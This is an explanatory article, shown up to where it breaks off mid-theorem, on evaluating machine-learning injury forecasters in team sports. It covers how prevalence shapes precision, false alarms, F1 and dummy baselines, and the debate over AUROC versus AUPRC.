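# Evaluating injury forecasters when injuries are rare: precision, false alarms and season simulation

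## What an injury forecaster predicts and how its errors are counted

An injury forecaster is a statistical model that uses an athlete's recent training data to estimate whether that athlete is about to get injured. Clubs in football, rugby and other team sports already collect most of the data such a model needs, including satellite tracking data and medical staff's notes. Interest in these models is partly financial. *Effective injury forecasting in soccer with GPS training data and machine learning* (Rossi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2018) cites research that puts the cost of injuries in Spanish professional football at about 188 million euros a season. A coach who gets a warning in time can rest the player or shorten the session. But a wrong warning keeps a fit player out, and staff who see enough wrong warnings will stop acting on them.

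Injuries are common over a season but rare in any one session. This makes injury forecasters hard to judge, because several familiar scores can look excellent for a forecaster that no club would want.

### The player-session and its label

The usual unit of prediction is the player-session, meaning one athlete on one training or match day. Each player-session has inputs that describe the player up to that point and a label that records what happened next. The modeller fits a model, often a decision tree or a logistic regression, to past player-sessions with known labels. The fitted model gives each new player-session a score, and the forecaster raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold.

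Most of the inputs measure training load. External load is the physical work an athlete does. A GPS unit with motion sensors records measures of it such as total distance, distance at high speed and the number of hard accelerations. Internal load is the body's response to that work. Clubs often estimate it by asking players how hard a session felt and multiplying the rating by the session's length. Tsenos, Kokkotis and colleagues (2026), in *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence*, found external load measures throughout the 11 studies they reviewed, but internal ones in only some.

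Wellness reports add the player's own account of sleep, fatigue, soreness and stress. In *Machine Learning Model Development and Evaluation for Non-contact Lower Limb Injury Risk*, Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues (2026) used six such items, which 129 professional rugby players in Ireland scored from 0 to 10 in a phone app. The researchers also used routine strength and flexibility tests, each player's number of previous injuries, and the number of days since the last one.

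Accumulated strain is hard to judge from one day's readings, so modellers add summaries of the preceding weeks. Carey, Ong and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive modelling of training loads and injury in Australian football*, averaged each load measure over 3, 6 and 21 days. Another popular summary is the acute:chronic workload ratio, which divides the load of about the last week by the load of about the last month. A high ratio means that work has suddenly increased. By adding summaries like these, Rossi and colleagues went from 12 GPS measures and six personal ones to 55 inputs for every player-session.

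In their data the label is 1 if the player gets injured in the next training session or game, and 0 otherwise. A player who pulls a muscle on Thursday usually walks off early, so Thursday's GPS file shows an unusually short session. A model given that file can detect an injury that has already happened instead of forecasting one. Rossi, Pappalardo and Cintia (2021), in *A Narrative Review for a Machine Learning Application in Sports*, therefore advise modellers to attach the injury label to the day before and delete the injury day itself. Otherwise there is leakage, which means the model uses information that would not have been available when the forecast was made.

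Nobody in the Irish rugby data was injured on a day without training or a match, so a forecast of "no injury" for a rest day is correct but useless. Leckey and colleagues made no forecasts for rest days. Their three seasons of data covered 141,384 player-days but only 53,320 recorded training and match exposures. The 261 injuries they studied amount to about 0.18% of the player-days and 0.49% of the exposures, so including rest days would have made injuries look much rarer and the forecasting task much easier.

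Modellers also choose what counts as an injury. Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning approaches to injury risk prediction in sport*, reviewed 38 studies and found little agreement on the definition. Eighteen explicitly counted only injuries that led to time lost. Most of those set the minimum absence at one day, but others set it at anywhere from two to nine days. Eighteen studies excluded contact injuries, usually because training-load records can't predict a kick from an opponent, and another 18 pooled contact and non-contact injuries. Some studies included injuries to any body part, while others looked only at the knee or the hamstring. In the rugby study, narrowing the definition from all time-loss injuries to non-contact, soft-tissue injuries of the lower limb cut the count from 1,047 to 261.

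These choices set the prevalence, or base rate, which is the share of player-sessions that carry the injury label. Published figures vary by a factor of about eight:

- Rossi and colleagues had a prevalence of about 2.4%, with 23 injuries in 952 player-sessions.
- Carey and colleagues had 0.3% for hamstring injuries and 1.4% for all non-contact injuries in the season they used for testing.
- Leckey and colleagues had 0.39% in their rugby test period, with 54 injuries in 13,833 player-sessions.

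The prediction window can change prevalence even more than the definition of injury does. Carey and colleagues also built models of whether an injury would occur within the next five days. With that label, prevalence in the same test season rose from 1.4% to 10.3% for non-contact injuries and from 0.3% to 1.9% for hamstring injuries, because the same injuries were each now marked on several player-sessions instead of one. A wider window also makes the alarm vaguer. "Some time in the next five days" gives a coach much less to act on than "tomorrow", and the 2024 review by Leckey and colleagues lists wide windows among the reasons why strong published results can have limited clinical use.

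Prevalence also changes even when the definition stays the same. At the Australian club, the rate of non-contact injuries fell from 3.5% of player-sessions over the first two seasons to 1.4% in the third.

### The table of outcomes

In an invented example, a squad of 25 players trains or plays four times a week for 40 weeks. For simplicity, nobody misses a session, which gives 4,000 player-sessions. An injury follows 40 of them, so prevalence is 1%.

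The invented squad's numbers are close to those of real squads. *Advanced feature engineering in Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio (ACWR) calculation for injury forecasting* covers one season of a professional Spanish squad, with 4,124 player-sessions from 23 players. *Epidemiology of Football Injuries of the German Bundesliga* reports an average of 53 injuries per squad per season in Germany's top division, and *Injury Incidence in Professional Football Is Highest During Mid- and Late-Season* (Çelebi and Sezik, 2026) reports 260 time-loss injuries over three seasons at one Turkish club. Both injury counts include contact injuries, which many forecasters leave out, so 40 is a reasonable figure for the invented squad.

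Suppose the forecaster correctly predicts half the injuries and raises a false alarm on 5% of the injury-free player-sessions. Each player-session falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the forecaster predicted an injury and whether one occurred.

| | Injury followed | No injury followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20 true alarms | 198 false alarms | 218 |
| No alarm | 20 missed injuries | 3,762 correct non-alarms | 3,782 |
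| Total | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

Recall is the share of injuries preceded by an alarm, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Medical papers usually call it sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of injury-free player-sessions with an alarm, here 198 of 3,960, or 5%. Many papers report its complement, specificity, which is 95%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms followed by an injury, here 20 of 218, or 9.2%.

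Recall and the false positive rate each use one column of the table, while precision uses the top row. A false positive rate of 5% can sound harmless even when more than nine alarms in ten are false, because the 5% applies to the very large column of cases without an injury. The coach of this squad would get five or six alarms a week, and one alarm every two weeks would be correct.

Researchers use these names loosely, so it helps to check which cells a figure comes from. Rossi, Pappalardo and Cintia gloss precision as "sensitivity" and recall as "specificity", although their formulas are the standard ones for precision and recall. In the rugby study, Leckey and colleagues describe 77 false alarms for each true one as a "high false-positive rate", but their model's false positive rate, as defined here, was only about 4.5%.

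All the counts depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more injuries but also flags more healthy players, sometimes many more. In *Why screening tests to predict injury do not work*, Bahr (2016) describes a jump-landing test that researchers gave to 205 young female athletes, nine of whom later tore a knee ligament. A strict cut-off flagged four of the nine, with a false positive rate of 7%. A looser cut-off flagged eight but raised the false positive rate to 30%. No cut-off could separate the injured athletes from the uninjured ones because their test results overlapped.

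Bahr also gives a table of real outcomes, with one row per player for a whole season. In a study of Icelandic footballers, a previous hamstring strain raised the odds of a new one more than sevenfold, the strongest such link he knew of. Even a risk factor this strong can produce mostly false alarms. Of the 74 players with a previous strain, 10 suffered a new one, a precision of 14%. The other nine new strains were in players with no previous strain.

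### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that are correct. For the invented squad, that is 20 true alarms plus 3,762 correct non-alarms out of 4,000, or 94.6%. A forecaster that never raises an alarm is correct 3,960 times out of 4,000, or 99%, so the model that predicts half the injuries scores lower than one that predicts none. Carey and colleagues cite the same problem, at a 1% injury rate, as a reason for not using the error rate.

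Compared with a forecaster that never raises an alarm, each true alarm adds one correct forecast and each false alarm removes one. The squad's forecaster gains 20 correct forecasts and loses 198, which explains the size of the gap. A forecaster therefore has higher accuracy than one that never raises an alarm only if more than half its alarms are true, meaning its precision is above 50%. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed injury and a false alarm, which few coaches or doctors would accept.

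Precision and recall can create the same distortion, because they can be computed for the "no injury" forecasts as well as for the alarms. In Rossi and colleagues' comparison, a dummy model that always predicts "no injury" has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 1.00 on the non-injury class, and zero for both on the injury class. Majumdar, Bakirov and colleagues (2022) warn in *Machine Learning for Understanding and Predicting Injuries in Football* that some studies average the two classes into a single score, which can mislead when one class is tiny. For the invented squad, an average weighted by class size would give a "precision" of 98.6%, even though the precision of the alarms is still 9.2%.

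### How prevalence sets precision

Precision depends on three quantities: the prevalence p, the recall R and the false positive rate F. Take N player-sessions. An injury follows pN of them, and the forecaster catches a share R of those, which gives pRN true alarms. The remaining (1 − p)N are injury-free and draw alarms at the rate F, which gives (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

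precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

For the squad this is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495), or 9.2% again. Writing the relation in odds shows more directly what an alarm does:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × (R / F)

Before any alarm, a player's odds of injury are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies those odds by R/F, which is 10 here, so they become 10 to 99. A player with an alarm has a 9.2% chance of injury, compared with about 0.5% for a player without one. The alarm is informative, but injury is still unlikely after one because the initial odds were so low.

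In the table below, this hypothetical forecaster's recall stays at 50% and its false positive rate at 5%, and only the prevalence changes. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half its alarms would be true. True and false alarms are then equal in number, so pR = (1 − p)F, which gives F = pR / (1 − p).

| Prevalence | Where it occurs | Precision | False alarms per true alarm | F needed for 50% precision |
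|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | Carey and colleagues, non-contact, five-day window | 53% | 0.9 | 5.7% |
| 2.4% | Rossi and colleagues | 20% | 4.1 | 1.2% |
| 1.4% | Carey and colleagues, non-contact | 12% | 7.0 | 0.71% |
| 1.0% | Invented squad | 9.2% | 9.9 | 0.51% |
| 0.39% | Leckey and colleagues, rugby | 3.8% | 26 | 0.20% |
| 0.3% | Carey and colleagues, hamstring | 2.9% | 33 | 0.15% |

At these low prevalences, precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence. For half its alarms to be correct, the invented squad's forecaster would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of its current rate. For hamstring injuries, at 0.3% prevalence, it could raise only one false alarm in about 660 injury-free player-sessions. Reducing false alarms can improve precision more than raising recall can, because recall cannot go above 100% and the false positive rate can still fall a long way.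 If the squad's forecaster caught all 40 injuries and still raised 198 false alarms, its precision would be 16.8%, the same as if it caught only 20 injuries but halved its false alarms to 99.

The same applies outside sport. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a medical test with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. A positive result is correct 82% of the time when half the population has the condition, but only 19% of the time when 5% has it. At the invented squad's rate of 1%, a positive result from the same test would be correct about 4% of the time.

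The table assumes that R and F stay constant while p changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes, but acknowledges that they can shift with the population under study. The assumption is weaker in injury forecasting, because prevalence often changes when the modeller redefines the injury or widens the window, and either change also alters what the model has to predict. A model that forecasts hamstring strains may well have higher recall than one that forecasts every non-contact injury. The table therefore shows the effect of prevalence alone, and does not predict how a particular model would perform with a new injury definition or window. It also shows why precision measured over a five-day window is a poor guide to precision for the next session.

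### Where the figures come from

A recall of 50% is informative only if researchers measure it on player-sessions that were not in the model's training data. They have three main ways of doing this.

- Random cross-validation splits the player-sessions at random into several parts and tests the model on each part in turn after training it on the others, without regard to date.
- A later-period test trains the model on earlier data and tests it once on a later block, as Carey and colleagues did with two seasons for training and a third for testing.
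- A season simulation replays the season in order, retraining the model at each step on past data only and forecasting the next step, as Rossi and colleagues did week by week.

Studies commonly use some form of cross-validation, as 32 of the 38 in the 2024 review by Leckey and colleagues did. Testing on later data is less common. Tsenos and colleagues found that only three of their 11 studies separated training and test data by time or made forecasts prospectively.

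The arithmetic of the four cells is undisputed, but researchers disagree about which score should be used to judge a forecaster and which test should produce that score.

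## The case for judging a forecaster by its alarms

Club staff see little of the forecaster except its alarms. Rossi and colleagues argue for precision and recall by considering a coach who follows every alarm and rests the flagged player for the next training session or match. If precision is low, this coach often rests players who would have stayed fit, which clubs particularly want to avoid with their key players. Low recall means that many players get hurt in training or matches without a warning.

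False alarms harm teams because squads are small. Rossi and colleagues call forecasters that often raise them "useless" because a shortage of players hurts results, and *Predicting Injuries in Football Based on Data Collected from GPS-Based Wearable Sensors* gives the same reason for wanting few of them. If the coach of the invented squad followed every alarm, each player would miss about eight sessions a season because of the 198 false ones. On average, the squad would be missing one fit player at every session, and sometimes two.

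A model can have respectable recall and specificity even when most of its alarms are false. Freitas, Mostafa and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting noncontact injuries of professional football players using machine learning*, warn that false alarms could lead coaches to sideline healthy players, but they do not report precision. Their most balanced model, built for a Portuguese first-division club, had a recall of 71% and a specificity of 74%. The two test sets together held 18 injuries in 6,172 records. At those rates the model would raise about 1,590 false alarms and 13 true ones, for a precision of about 0.8%.

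### Alarms per week and alarm fatigue

Hospitals face a similar problem with early warning scores, which flag patients whose condition may be about to worsen. Such deterioration occurs on about 2% of patient-days. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) recommends reporting recall together with a measure of the workload the alarms create. It compares two invented scores on a ward of 100 patients. One catches 85% of deteriorations but calls staff 16 times a day, and only one call in nine is correct. The other catches 70% with six calls a day, and about one in three is correct. Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the second, because the first would disrupt the ward's work for a modest gain in recall.

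The same measures are easy to compute for a squad. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which assesses a hospital warning score, gives formulas for the alert rate and for the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one true case. For the invented squad, with 100 player-sessions a week, they become:

- Alarms per week = share of player-sessions with an alarm × player-sessions per week = 5.45% × 100, or about 5.5.
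- Alarms per true alarm = 1 / precision, or 10.9.
- False alarms per true alarm = 1 / precision − 1, or 9.9.

A coach can understand these figures without knowing any statistics.

When most alarms are false, staff may stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the Irish rugby study, the best model raised about four alarms per provincial team each week, and Leckey and colleagues expect so many false alarms to desensitise medical staff. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* finds no agreed definition of the term, but general agreement that it involves desensitisation and that frequent false alarms are one cause.

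Direct measurements from hospitals are less dramatic. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow confirmation of high-severity alarms by one second, but only 4.8 to slow confirmation of low-severity alarms by the same amount. The number of alarms therefore had little effect on how quickly staff responded to urgent ones. A club would get a few alarms a week, so any fatigue there would have to come from how often they are wrong, which these figures do not measure. It is reasonable to expect alarm fatigue in clubs, but the evidence for it is indirect.

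Very rare alarms can also cause problems. In the experience of Romero-Brufau and colleagues, staff who seldom get an alert become unfamiliar with the response procedure.

### When staff can check only a few players

Medical staff often have a fixed amount of time. If a physiotherapist can check k players before each session, the forecaster only needs to identify the k players with the highest scores. Precision at k is the share of those players who then get injured.

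Suppose the invented squad's physiotherapist checks one player before each of the season's 160 sessions. Choosing players at random would find between one and two of the 40 injuries on average. If no two injuries fell in the same session, a perfect forecaster would find all 40, but its precision would be only 25% because the other 120 sessions have no injury. Evaluators should therefore compare precision at k with the highest value possible, not with 100%.

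A fixed number of alarms also makes forecasters easier to compare. If two forecasters each raise 160 alarms over the same season, the one with more true alarms has both higher precision and higher recall, so nobody has to decide which matters more. But a fixed k flags somebody before even the lightest session, and may leave out players in a crowded week when several are at risk. A monthly allowance of checks would be more flexible.

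### F1 and F-beta

Researchers often want a single number, and the usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With TP for true alarms, FP for false alarms and FN for missed injuries:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the invented squad, F1 is 40 / (40 + 198 + 20), or 0.155. The ordinary average of the forecaster's 9.2% precision and 50% recall is about 0.30. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two, so high recall alone cannot produce a high F1. A forecaster that raises an alarm for every player-session has 1% precision and 100% recall. Their ordinary average is 0.505, but F1 is only 0.020.

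Precision alone can mislead as well. *No More False Alert* describes a model that forecasts next-day health deterioration from care records. A new training method cut its false alarms from 135 to 74 and raised its true alarms from 7 to 11, so precision rose from 4.9% to 12.9%. But F1 was still only 0.066, which at that precision implies a recall of about 4%, so the improved model missed nearly all the deteriorations.

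Publishing precision, recall and F1 together also lets readers check them against each other. Rossi and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.41, a mean recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.65 for one of the models they tested, a random forest. But that precision and recall give an F1 of only 0.56. Averaging over the 10,000 repetitions cannot explain the difference, because the mean of many F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the mean precision and recall.

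F-beta is a general version of F1 that lets the user give recall more or less weight:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

In the second form, a missed injury counts β² times as much as a false alarm, so the two count equally in F1, where β is 1. Setting β to 2 makes a missed injury count as much as four false alarms and raises the invented squad's score to 0.265. With β at 0.5, a false alarm counts as much as four missed injuries, and the score falls to 0.110.

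### Dummy forecasters and averaged scores

An F1 of 0.155 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Rossi and colleagues used four dummy forecasters, simple rules that any useful model should beat. One always raises an alarm, one never does, and one raises alarms at random, at the rate injuries occur. The fourth raises an alarm for any player with a previous injury. This rule is the most demanding comparison, since a club can apply it without GPS data.

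The precision of random alarms equals the prevalence on average, however many are raised. More alarms increase recall without lowering precision, so among forecasters with no information, the one that always raises an alarm has the highest F1. At prevalence p that score is 2p / (1 + p), or about twice the prevalence when injuries are rare. The table applies three of the dummies to the invented squad. Its last two columns average the F1 scores of the injury and non-injury classes, first with equal weights and then weighted by class size.

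| Forecaster | Precision | Recall | F1, injury class | F1, equal weights | F1, weighted by class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The squad's forecaster | 9.2% | 50% | 0.155 | 0.563 | 0.964 |
| Always alarm | 1% | 100% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Never alarm | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0.497 | 0.985 |
| Random at the base rate | 1% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.980 |

The average weighted by class size ranks the squad's forecaster below both guessing and never raising an alarm. The equal-weight average ranks all three correctly, but it gives a score of almost 0.5 to a forecaster that finds no injuries.

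Majumdar and colleagues recommend using recall and F1 for the injury class alone, and checking precision and specificity to guard against too many false alarms. Of the football studies they reviewed, only the one by Rossi and colleagues explicitly reported precision and recall for each class. Two of the others mentioned no baseline.

Recent studies contain clear examples of the failure that separate scores would expose. One of the models that Freitas and colleagues tested was 99.71% accurate but caught no injuries, the same result as never raising an alarm. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* describes a model with 75% accuracy that labelled nearly every test case as low risk. Its equal-weight F1 of 0.286 was low enough to arouse suspicion, but only the separate recall figure shows that the model missed every high-risk case.

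### Workload-ratio and monotony rules

Rossi and colleagues also tested two methods that clubs already used to estimate injury risk. The first was the acute:chronic workload ratio. Earlier research in cricket had linked a ratio above 2 to an injury risk two to four times higher, but no session in their football data exceeded 2. They found the most injuries after sessions with a ratio below 1, so they tested the rule "raise an alarm if the ratio is below 1" on each of their 12 GPS measures. They chose the direction of the rule using the same season they tested it on, which should have favoured the rule.

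The second method used training monotony, which is the mean daily load over a week divided by the standard deviation of the daily load. A high value means the player did about the same amount of work every day. For each GPS measure, the rule raised an alarm when monotony was in the range with the highest injury rate.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ratio, average of 12 rules | 3% | 80% |
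| Workload ratio, explosive distance only | 4% | 91% |
| Workload ratio, majority vote of the 12 | 6% | 48% |
| Monotony, average of 12 rules | 3% | 10% |
| Previous injury only | 4% | 43% |
| Always alarm | 2% | 100% |
| Random at the base rate | 6% | 5% |

The workload-ratio rules have high recall, but recall doesn't account for false alarms. The rule based on explosive distance caught 91% of injuries, more than the 80% that Rossi and colleagues report for their decision tree in random cross-validation. It also raised an alarm on 57% of injury-free player-sessions, which is about 530 false alarms in 23 weeks, or 23 a week for a squad of 26. Its precision was barely better than that of always raising an alarm. The monotony rules were no more precise and missed most injuries, and five of the 12 caught none.

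The random dummy's precision of 6% is higher than the average for either method only by luck. With 23 injuries in the data, a recall of 5% means about one correct alarm. Precision based on so few correct alarms is a very rough estimate, and a small difference between two forecasters may be due to chance.

### Prevalence, thresholds and past decisions

Precision changes with prevalence, so a club with more injuries can report a higher figure for an equally good model. This is useful within a club, because its staff have to deal with the alarms that occur at its own injury rate, but comparisons between clubs need an adjustment. One simple option is to divide precision by prevalence. The injury rate after an alarm is about nine times the base rate for the invented squad's forecaster, but less than twice the base rate for the explosive-distance rule. Publishing all four cells of the table of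 outcomes is better still, because readers can then recalculate precision for their own injury rate.

Precision also depends on the threshold, and a researcher can choose one that makes the model look good. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend reporting results at every threshold that staff might use. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines all thresholds into one number, but that number doesn't describe the alarms a particular club would get.

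The objection to F1 is harder to answer. Like accuracy, F1 gives a missed injury and a false alarm equal weight. When researchers also use F1 to set the threshold, as Leckey and colleagues did, this equal weighting determines how many alarms staff receive. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting precision and recall separately or by comparing forecasters at the same number of alarms.

Precision is also hard to measure because staff may already have prevented some of the injuries. Carey and colleagues note that fitness staff at the Australian club knew the research on training load and considered it when planning sessions. If they eased a player's training and the player stayed fit, a model's warning about that player counts as a false alarm, even though it may have been right. Precision measured on past seasons could therefore be too low, by an amount that can't be determined from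 the records.

### Whether recall should come first

Some researchers would accept many false alarms to avoid missing an injury. Blood-donor screening is a medical precedent. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old donor who repeatedly tested positive for HIV on a test with almost 100% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Infection was so rare among donors like her that she had only about a 4% chance of having the virus. They argue that testing for such rare conditions makes sense when a missed case has severe consequences and the test is cheap and easy. They add that low precision can be acceptable in early warning scores because staff can confirm or dismiss an alert with a brief assessment.

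Carey and colleagues show what this preference would mean for hamstring injuries. They assumed that a missed injury is as bad as 50, 100 or 1,000 needlessly modified sessions, and estimated the best results their model could achieve in each case. The last two columns below convert their rates into approximate counts for the test season, which had 13 hamstring injuries.

| Cost of a missed injury, in needlessly modified sessions | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Injuries caught | False alarms |
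|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 0.4% | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 54% | 11% | 1% | 7 | 510 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 53% | 0.5% | 12 | 2,470 |

The club would have to modify more than half of its injury-free player-sessions to catch nearly every hamstring injury. Alarms that frequent don't help staff decide whom to protect. F-beta also rewards too many alarms when β is large. If a missed injury counts as much as 100 false alarms, always raising an alarm scores 0.505 for the invented squad, while the squad's forecaster scores 0.479.

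How many false alarms a club should accept depends on what it does after an alarm. A short conversation or an extra strength test takes little effort, so staff might reasonably accept ten false alarms for each true one. Freitas and colleagues suggest changing the alarm threshold during the season, lowering it early on to keep more players fit and raising it before big matches, when the coach may accept more risk.

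Resting a player is much more disruptive, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious the injuries are. If the coach rested a player for one session after each of the invented squad's 218 alarms, the squad would lose 218 player-sessions. In Rossi and colleagues' data, an injury kept a player out for an average of six days, or about three and a half sessions at four a week, so preventing 20 such injuries would save only about 70 player-sessions. In the rugby study, the eight injuries that the best model caught kept players out for an average of 26 days each, and preventing 20 of those would save about 300 player-sessions. These estimates favour the forecaster because they assume that missing one session always prevents the injury rather than postponing it.

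## The case for judging a forecaster by how it ranks players

Counting alarms requires a threshold, and a researcher comparing models often has no good reason to pick one. The club may not yet have decided what staff will do after an alarm, or how many false alarms staff can tolerate. The researcher can instead look at how a model's scores rank the player-sessions. A good forecaster ranks those that precede an injury above the others.

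Two scores summarise this order, AUROC and AUPRC. Many researchers prefer AUPRC when the event is rare, but several recent papers dispute their reasons.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where there are no alarms, to the top right, where every player-session has one. Random scores flag injury and non-injury cases at the same rate, so their curve follows the diagonal. The invented squad's forecaster has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, which is a point far above the diagonal.

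AUROC is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen injury case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-injury case, so you can calculate it by comparing every injury case with every non-injury case and finding the share of pairs in the right order.

Suppose a model ranks ten players by injury risk before a session, and the players it ranked 2nd and 9th get injured. Pairing each injured player with each of the eight uninjured players gives 16 pairs. The player ranked 2nd is above seven of the uninjured players, and the one ranked 9th is above one. The injured player is therefore ranked higher in eight of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.5. By this measure the model is no better than chance, even though it ranked one of the injured players 2nd.

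AUROC does not depend on prevalence, because it is built from recall, which uses only the positive cases, and the false positive rate, which uses only the negative cases. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* with three simulated models of different quality. They kept each model's score distributions for positive and negative cases fixed and changed only the ratio of positives to negatives, from 1:1 to 1:99. AUROC stayed constant for each model and always ranked the three correctly, while AUPRC changed drastically.

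This makes AUROC convenient for comparing squads or seasons. The Australian club's rate of non-contact injuries fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. If a forecaster's recall had stayed at 50% and its false positive rate at 5%, its precision would have fallen from 27% to 12%, even though it separated injury cases from the others as well as before.

But the pairs can come from different days. If injuries are more common in matches than in training, a forecaster can get a good AUROC by scoring every match day above every training day, even if its scores don't help the coach identify which player is at risk. To measure how well a model ranks the players available on one day, the evaluator has to compare only pairs from the same session.

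### The precision-recall curve, AUPRC and average precision

The precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. For random scores, the curve is a flat line at about the prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives baselines of 0.5 for balanced data and 0.09 for data with ten negative cases per positive one. For the invented squad, the baseline is 0.01. An AUPRC of 0.10 would therefore be ten times what guessing achieves, even though it would look very low next to a typical AUROC.

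Researchers usually calculate AUPRC as average precision. They go down the ranking, note the precision at each injured player, and average the results. In the ten-player example, the injured players rank second and ninth, so precision is 1/2 at the first and 2/9 at the second. Average precision is (1/2 + 2/9) / 2, or 0.361.

Drawing straight lines between a few known points on the precision-recall curve can greatly overstate the area under it. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 433 positive and 56,164 negative cases, a prevalence of 0.8%. The only known point has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. Joining it to the end of the curve with a straight line gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031, because precision drops steeply once false alarms start. A small decision tree gives many player-sessions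 the same score, so the known points on its curve are also far apart. Average precision avoids the problem because it draws no sloping lines between points.

The prevalence is also only an approximate baseline for average precision. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the exact expected value for a random order. For a complete ranking of N cases with m positives it is

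expected average precision = (1/N) × [N(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H(N − m)/(N − 1)]

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For ten players and two injuries this gives 0.371, far above the prevalence of 0.2, so the example's 0.361 is slightly worse than guessing. The gap shrinks as the data grow, but it can still matter in a small study. Random scores would average 0.012 for the invented squad, where prevalence is 0.010, and 0.031 for Rossi and colleagues' data, where it is 0.024.

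### Where the preference for AUPRC comes from

The usual argument for AUPRC is that injury-free player-sessions are so numerous that AUROC hides the false alarms that matter most to users. If the invented squad's false alarms doubled from 198 to 396, the false positive rate would rise from 5% to 10%, a short step along the ROC curve's horizontal axis, while precision would fall from 9.2% to 4.8%.

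Majumdar and colleagues note in their football review that AUROC can mislead when data are imbalanced. The same warning still appears in general guides such as *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), which calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance and the precision-recall curve often more informative.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, tried to find the source of the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, using language models for part of the screening, and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only works that never make it. The most common wrong citation is Davis and Goadrich, which appears as a source in 144 of the papers.

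Davis and Goadrich prefer precision-recall curves for highly imbalanced data and warn that ROC curves can look too optimistic, but they never say that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better score. That area averages precision over every recall, including many that no club would use, while the curve itself lets a reader find the precision at a recall that suits them.

Their main theorem is that, on a given dataset, if one model's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of its precision-recall curve. That model then scores at least as well on both AUROC and AUPRC, however rare injuries are. The two measures can rank the models differently only when the curves cross, meaning that one model is better at high thresholds and the other at low ones.

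Saito and Rehmsmeier come closer to the popular claim. They simulated two models with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which placed more of its positive cases at the very top, and AUPRC separated the two. They also consider AUPRC effective for comparing models, but their final recommendation is for the precision-recall plot. *VAE-Inf* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it credits them with demonstrating that AUPRC is more informative under heavy imbalance.

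Both papers include a case in which the two areas give conflicting results at a prevalence close to the invented squad's. Davis and Goadrich constructed an example, while Saito and Rehmsmeier tested real software that searches for genes of a small type of RNA.

| Source | Model | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Goadrich | Curve I | 1.0% | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Davis and Goadrich | Curve II | 1.0% | 0.875 | 0.038 |
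| Saito and Rehmsmeier | MiRFinder | 0.8% | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| Saito and Rehmsmeier | RNAmicro | 0.8% | 0.886 | 0.054 |

The model with curve I ranks more than half of the positive cases near the top and the rest badly. The model with curve II ranks most cases fairly well but puts few positives at the top. A club that could act on only a few alarms would want the first model, even though it has the lower AUROC. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC can therefore matter a great deal, but this example does not show that class imbalance is the reason to choose AUPRC. At the same prevalence, a user who needed to find nearly every positive case might prefer the second model.

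### What each area rewards

McDermott and colleagues make the difference precise. Their Theorem 1 writes both areas as averages over the injury cases. Set the threshold t at the score of each injury case in turn. Let F(t) be the false positive rate at that threshold, A(t) the share of all player-sessions that draw an alarm, and p the prevalence. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [F(t) / A(t)]

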